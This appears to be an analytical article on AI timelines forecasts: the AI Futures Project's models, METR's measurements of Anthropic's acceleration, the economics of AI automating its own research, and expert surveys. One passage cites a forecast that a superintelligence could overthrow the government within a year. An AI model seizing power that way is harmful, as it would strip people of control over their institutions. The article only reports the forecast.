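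The company surveys bear on both the current uplift and its growth, so someone who distrusts them will usually want to change both inputs. The Automated Coder arrives in 2034 with an uplift of 1.2x and a growth input of 14 months, and in spring 2027 with 4x and 3.5 months.

The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption of a steady doubling time, which has little evidence to support it. As the project points out, exaggeration doesn't affect the growth rate if employees always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor. But the 1.25x is a median among staff who were especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth between the two surveys could come from comparing different people and different averages.

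Uplift still has one great advantage over time horizons, because its target is easier to interpret. It is hard to say whether an AI with a one-year horizon could replace a company's programmers. But if AI makes those programmers 20 times faster, they could produce only a small fraction of the company's output without it.

### From coding to superintelligence

An Automated Coder could write and run experiments without necessarily knowing which ones are worth running. The project calls this second skill research taste: choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its full model uses taste to get from coding to a series of later milestones:

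- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** can also match the best human researcher's taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. To meet the project's test, it would have to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.
- **Superintelligence** is further above the best humans than they are above the typical professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

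The model has 33 inputs by Kwa's count. The forecaster gives a range for each one. A program then draws a value from each range, simulates a future from those values, and repeats this many times. The probability of reaching a milestone by a given year is the share of simulations that reach it by then. According to the project, only some of the inputs have a basis in data, and "the rest are intuitive guesses".

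In each simulation, AI speeds up research, which raises effective compute, which in turn improves the AI. This loop becomes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability caused by AI improving AI, if the AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. Suppose the first doubling of AI's contribution to research takes a year. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, five of them take 7.4 years. If each takes 30% less time, five take 2.8 years, and even an unlimited number would take no more than about 3.3 years.

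Those two cases come from the project's numbers. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. In the December 2025 model, with inputs from the project's Eli Lifland, each doubling took 20% longer in the median case if only taste improved, although doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. That model gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. In August the forecasters slowed this stage a little more because they realised that a company must train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

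This is the least tested part of the model. Developers have years of data on how well AI writes code but very little on research taste. The project describes its step from research skill to general ability as very rough. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusted the model's forecast of how fast this stage would go less than its forecast of when the Automated Coder would arrive.

### Three methods and one forecaster

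The August update added a third way to date the Automated Coder, based on the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expected revenue growth to slow and used a median of fivefold to sevenfold growth a year. They then guessed how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder.

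That guess is again the weak point. With sixfold annual growth, a guess ten times higher delays the predicted date by 15 months. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. A cruder version from December 2025 started with industry revenue of about $20 billion and assumed it would keep growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project conceded that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off.

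With Kokotajlo's inputs, time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so the agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident. He saw a fourth sign in the pace of events compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first put that pace at about 65% of the scenario's speed and later at 75%. Extending it gives mid-2027.

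But the same person chose all the inputs. The data don't settle the level each method requires, so a forecaster who already expects 2028 can unintentionally choose levels that lead there. The project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased in this way, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing. Lifland had already seen the results of the simple uplift model when he set his own inputs for uplift.

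An earlier revision shows how a forecaster's overall impression can affect an input. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings. At the four months per doubling he was then using, the cut alone brought the date forward by about six months. He may well have been right, but he was using his sense of how close AI was to set a figure that was supposed to describe the required horizon.

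The methods share an author, and the measures they use are linked. Time horizons, uplift and revenue all rise as the same few companies' models improve, and the full model projects all three from one forecast of effective compute. If that forecast is too high, all three dates will be too early. The agreement between the dates therefore shows that Kokotajlo's guesses are consistent with one another, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between three people who made their forecasts independently.

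Kwa's model comes closer to an outside check. It has 8 inputs, doesn't use time horizons, and deliberately leaves out both superexponential growth and complete automation. Its median date for AI doing 99% of AI research is in 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his own model, later dates require both that automation follows slowly from better AI and that research gets harder quickly. But he built the model in about 15 hours, and it isn't fully independent either, because he took its inputs from other timelines models and from asking around.

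The project's forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgment. In August, Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He had done the same in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and he said 2030, which he now thinks was the closer estimate. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. He also lowered the chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government or company choosing to slow it. The project made this assumption clear only in August.

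### How the project's dates have moved

The scenario in *AI 2027* ran at about the pace of Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By the time they published it, in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the first milestone was already a year later. Since then the two men's medians have moved back and forth:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
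|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so some rows aren't directly comparable. A superhuman coder is slightly more capable than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is a later step than either. The change from the April dates to the November dates is therefore bigger than it appears.

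The delay in December 2025 came mostly from a better forecasting model, not from disappointing AI. With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and a bug exaggerated the early speed-up. The other three years came equally from new inputs, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

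In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again, this time because of evidence. METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, three new models continued it, and Anthropic's coding tool had reached $2.5 billion in annual revenue nine months after its release. The dates changed very little in the August update, even though the methods changed a great deal.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which had the fastest progress. The authors now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and put the chance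 of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

If METR is right, the correction of December 2025 went too far. It lowered the model's estimate of how much AI contributes to research before it can fully automate coding, and that estimate then turned out to be too low. Three methods had agreed on a later date shortly before the new evidence appeared, so their agreement had offered little protection against an error they shared.

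To get new dates, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler methods give later dates. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.

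Filtering a model in this way is legitimate, but the result is fragile when so few simulations pass the filter. Those that pass have unusual combinations of inputs, which also determine what happens next. If the true speed-up is 1.3 instead of 1.7, the filter has kept the wrong simulations. The simpler methods have the same problem, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic, much of which outsiders can't see.

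The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks people are revising their dates too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, so AI would account for less of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and notes that with exponential growth a small change in acceleration can move a date a lot.

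Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do everything else. The project's model treats this step as more of the same kind of progress, so faster research brings both dates forward. People who expect AGI much later often reject that link because they think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields, which programming skill can't supply. METR studied only research inside an AI company, so its findings can support the project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher but give those people no reason to change their minds about when AI will be able to do everything else.

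## Will AI speed up its own development, and what could slow it?

The forecasts that moved to 2027 in November depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps find better algorithms, which produce AI that can do more of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, while a better chip takes years to design and manufacture.

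By one estimate, OpenAI has enough computing power to do the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI reaches expert level at research and costs no more to run than it does now. The leading companies employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and the estimate counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's daily work because models wrote about that many in a test on research tasks lasting up to eight hours.

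Even 20 million researchers would not guarantee acceleration, because the easy discoveries come first and each further improvement takes more work.

### When the loop accelerates

Suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles research effort, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many doublings of efficiency come from each doubling of effort. Economists call this number the returns to research effort, or *r*.

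If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, which quadruples the effort, so growth keeps accelerating. If *r* is a half, doubling the effort improves efficiency by only 41%, so the software keeps getting better, but more and more slowly. Growth stays steady only if *r* is exactly 1.

In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, *A* is software efficiency and

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

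Here *c* is a constant, *λ* describes how much faster work goes with more researchers, and *β* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate rises with *A* only if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is larger than 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues rely on their results. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and values above 1 suggest acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

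Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. With the average of the central estimates, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. With an *r* of 0.7 (*λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 1), each doubling would take 23% longer than the one before, and the same nine doublings would take about nine years.

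The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which is a crude proxy. Their data also come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so their estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more computing power. If so, *r* would be lower once computing power stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to more researchers, though a genius may be able to do what no number of mediocre researchers could. Eventually *r* has to fall below 1, because there are physical limits to how efficient software can be.

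### Is the loop already strong enough?

People still do much of the work of developing AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI's contribution could already be enough to keep progress getting faster, even if a company added no more staff or computers.

One analysis measures AI ability with the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The analysis assumes that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, so the feedback loop between AI ability and AI research sustains itself if the extra 4.5 points roughly double research effort in turn, which requires each point to make research about 15% more productive.

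The best available estimate is that AI makes programmers about 9% more productive for each point its score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was uncertain. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI now makes them four times as productive. If they are right, the gain over those 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

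This result depends heavily on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also cite one of tenfold growth, which would lower the requirement to about 7% per point. The loop would already meet that requirement. However, the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. All of these figures are also averages over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

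Their conclusion is compatible with that of Chan and colleagues, because the loop may be too weak to sustain itself today but could become strong enough once AI can do nearly all of the research.

### The slowest part of research

The main objection to a rapid acceleration is that some parts of research will stay slow. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole job. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

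overall speed-up = 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If coding takes half of research time and becomes instant, the other half still takes as long as before, so research at most doubles in speed. The table gives other cases.

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | That part is 4x faster | 20x faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2x |
| 80% | 2.5x | 4.2x | 5x |
| 95% | 3.5x | 10.3x | 20x |

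*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The speedup shrinks at each step because engineering is only part of researchers' work, better algorithms depend on more than that work, and AI progress depends on more than better algorithms.

People who expect rapid acceleration reply that the share of work only people can do will shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of its existing AI researchers, which doesn't help with tasks that only people can do. Greater capability reduces the number of those tasks. If their share of the work falls from a half to a quarter and then to an eighth, the maximum speed-up rises from 2x to 4x and then to 8x. The objection is therefore strongest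 if some tasks remain hard to automate for a long time, and Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.

AI may also run out of easy things to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If training involves two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, training will still cost at least as much as the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

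### Experiments need computers

AI research is slowed partly by the time it takes to run experiments on a limited number of chips. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of released models. If those chips were already in full use, ten times as many researchers would mostly have to wait for them.

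How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed the formula

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With a fixed number of chips, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. There is no upper limit to the speed-up, but the returns are poor. If labour and chips can't replace each other at all, extra labour has no effect once the chips are fully used. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used companies' past spending to test which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

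Better judgement could get more out of each experiment. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, an AI that chooses experiments well enough to raise this to one in ten doubles the rate of discovery without more chips. There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is easier to test, and may be easier to do, than choosing a whole research direction.

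Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate the results to larger models. Chan and colleagues think the compute objection depends on how well this works. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, but it might if small experiments remain informative. Better algorithms don't automatically remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for both the experiments and the largest training runs by the same proportion.

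Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips. A large training run can take three months or more, and a company can't learn everything about the resulting model before the run ends. The company can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, but nobody knows by how much.

### How much faster do programmers work with AI?

Assessing these arguments requires measuring how much AI helps developers. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

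Later models seem to have reversed the result. METR's follow-up, described in February 2026, suggests that AI now speeds developers up substantially, but the trial no longer measures the size of the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to risk doing that work without AI. For example, if a developer withholds the tasks that AI makes four times as fast and submits only those it makes 10% faster, the trial finds a speed-up of 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed.

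Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, so the time a task takes is a weaker measure of their output. Someone who used to finish one task in 90 minutes might now work on three at once and finish them all in two hours. Each task takes longer, but output per hour is 2.25 times as high.

Surveys avoid both problems but depend on people's impressions. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4x. The 2025 trial showed that people can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. The surveys may still be useful, because they concern much better models and the people answering them have had more practice.

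Trials and surveys also measure different things. A trial compares the time people need for tasks they had already planned to do. Someone answering a survey may also count work that wouldn't have been worth doing without AI, such as building a tool to view one experiment's results. That work has some value, but less than you might expect from its volume, since the person had chosen to do without it. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but few people would conclude that they achieved eight times as much.

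A measure of finished work would be more useful, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. According to Chan and colleagues, the share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If this removed 26% of the working time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. AI also helps with the rest, so the true figure may be higher.

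### Is Anthropic already accelerating?

Faster improvement in the models themselves could also be a sign of the feedback loop. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, based partly on the company's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

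When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'.

Anthropic gave a similar estimate in a public document in August, saying that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

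Faster AI progress doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. It estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, but has low confidence in that figure.

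Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently rules out one alternative explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training. Growth in the computing power used for experiments remains a possible explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Using Greenblatt's formula, he calculates that AI would have to increase effective labour about 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress without more chips, but only twofold if the chips available for experiments also double. In the second case, he calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

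If he is right, the loop still exists, but its strength depends partly on how long Anthropic can keep buying more chips. A loop that relied on software alone could continue after spending levelled off. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Better algorithms or bigger computers?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Until recently, most outsiders assumed that leading models improved largely because developers trained them with more computation. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*,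 adds that this count includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, a commenter notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

Researchers outside the companies estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same performance. For example, matching GPT-2's skill at predicting text took 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019, or about 2.5 times less each year. The following estimates are by Ho, Whitfill and their coauthors, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues or Chan and colleagues. The last column gives the share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms if training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, close to its average since 2010.

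| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Algorithms' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training on text | 3x | 42% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All stages of training | 3.5x | 45% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a given level of ability | about 6x | 54% |
| Ho, 2026 | All stages of training | 10x | 60% |

The higher estimates fit Kaplan's account better. Algorithms' share would also be larger if a company's training computation grew more slowly than 4.5-fold a year. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they have little reliable data on how much computation developers have used since 2024.

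Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover better algorithms. Many algorithms also work best at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all chatbots, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for initial training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

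Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough computing power to use them. Even if AI research then produced brilliant algorithms, models would stop improving soon after the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Chips, power, money and data

The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would grow more than a thousandfold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2030.

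Forecasts for electricity are far lower. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters to forecast the capacity of the world's largest data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. For the end of 2030, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast of 92 gigawatts from the experts and 86 from the superforecasters, both within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108.

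If data-centre capacity grows from 36 to 92 gigawatts, it increases only 2.6-fold. For AI computing power to grow a thousandfold, each gigawatt would have to provide about 400 times as much AI computation. That is hard to believe in six years, even though chips are becoming more efficient and AI can take over capacity from other uses. So either the electricity forecasts are much too low or the growth in AI computing power will slow considerably before 2030.

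Local opposition makes the second possibility more likely. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Over three years, developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion.

Funding could also limit AI development. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their spending, so if investors lose confidence, the industry could slow well before it runs out of customers. Some members of FRI's panel already thought the high valuations and the rush to build data centres were a bubble. Even with confident investors, spending can't triple every year for long. An industry that spent 1% of the world's output and tripled its spending every year would need the entire output after little more than four years.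 AI could ease this limit by making the economy grow faster, but only if it had large effects outside the AI companies.

AI developers may run short of data before anything else. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The method also suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and see whether the result improves. It suits biology less well, because feedback there comes from slow, expensive experiments. A data shortage would therefore slow progress unevenly, and might hold back AI's work on its own development less than its usefulness in other fields.

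### What if spending growth slows?

The table uses a simple calculation to show how much the feedback loop affects the pace of AI development. It starts from the growth rates in Thomas Kwa's model and gives the time a further thousandfold increase in effective compute would take under different assumptions.

| Scenario | Algorithms, per year | Computing power, per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
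|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth continues | 5x | 2.6x | 2.7 |
| Growth in computing power slows | 5x | 1.5x | 3.4 |
| Computing power stops growing | 5x | 1x | 4.3 |
| It stops, and algorithms slow for lack of experiments | 2x | 1x | 10 |
| It stops, but AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 25x | 1x | 2.1 |

Slower spending alone delays the increase by less than two years. The large differences come from how fast algorithms improve. In the fourth row, researchers can't make progress without a growing supply of chips, and the wait nearly quadruples. In the last row, AI more than makes up for the missing chips.

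Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect AI to automate its own research in 2027, so on their forecasts a slowdown in the growth of computing power around 2029 would come too late to matter much. But if automation hasn't arrived by then, forecasters who share their view should do more than move their dates back a year or two. Much of the probability they gave to the early 2030s assumes that computing power will keep growing quickly. Without that growth, they should spread that probability over later decades, which would make automation less likely in each year from 2030 than in the years just before it.

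Forecasters with later dates already expect some of these limits to slow progress, so the same slowdown would move their median dates less. They would have more reason to reconsider if spending levelled off but models kept improving at the old rate, because that would mean software could advance without the growing supply of chips that they consider essential.

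## Why do forecasters with the same evidence disagree?

Most people who work on AI give later dates than Kokotajlo and Lifland. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tracks their views through monthly surveys of a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP. FRI also puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have top records in past forecasting tournaments, and to members of the public.

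In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

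The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is easy to misread. An expert with exactly these views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and reaches 50% only around 2057. The same expert gives it a 20% chance by 2039, which is high for something often described as decades away.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. On average, they gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. The December 2024 survey produced the 2054 date for a Millennium Prize problem.

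Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus. Its main AGI question requires one system to pass several tests. One is assembling a model car, and another, described in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to expose the system as a machine. In early 2025 the median forecast was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By late October it had moved to June 2033, with the middle half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. A copy of the page that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gives September 2032. The crowd therefore pushed its date back in 2025 and brought it forward in 2026, as Kokotajlo did.

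Several people gave much earlier dates on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and blog in November 2026. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of chatbots from human feedback, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel also brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), and gave his own forecast separately (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

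| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
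| Metaculus users | March 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a robotic one | September 2032 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence could overthrow the government | One in three within a year |

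### How the question changes the answer

Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. In autumn 2025, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2027 but a fully general one in October 2033 (Barnett 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*). The dates are six years apart because the tests for weakly general AI are easier.

The 69-year gap between the two dates from the 2023 survey is harder to explain, since occupations are only bundles of tasks. Both definitions also cover what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and exclude jobs such as jury service where being human matters in itself. Yet the date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks in all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare.

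They don't know why, but they point to two differences in how the questions were asked. Only the researchers who forecast tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The researchers who forecast occupations had first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking about the hardest job may have made full automation seem more distant. At least one of the two dates must be a poor guide to what AI researchers believe.

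Forecasters also give different dates for the same event when the question is worded differently. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers for the years by which they would give an event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It asked the other half for the chance of the event happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) with the first wording and 34 years away (about 2057) with the second. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the researchers' expertise or temperament can't explain the difference.

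This wording effect is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But AI Impacts used both wordings each time, so the effect should largely cancel out when comparing the surveys. The survey is therefore better evidence for a shift toward earlier dates than for 2047 as the date researchers really expect.

Probability estimates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In an earlier FRI survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

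LEAP has another problem because it asks forecasters to predict what the panel will later say. FRI does this so that it can score answers about events that have no objective test, such as "rapid AI progress". In one question, it described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. FRI's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but FRI corrected the wording after critics objected.

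The share of a panel expected to vote for an outcome can't be read as the probability of that outcome, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal also shows that a forecast of the panel's verdict can differ from a forecast of the event. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel declares rapid progress is then 21% + 15%, or 36%. titotal acknowledges that the error affected only one question out of 18, and FRI replied that it had no large effect on the report's results.

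The 2026 AGI question avoids the first mistake, because FRI asked for a probability, but it still depends on the panel's verdict. With titotal's error rates, someone who is 80% sure of AGI would answer 76%, but someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by some earlier date would answer 27%. The LEAP figures are therefore least reliable for early dates, which matter most for the argument that AI will stay safe for ten years.

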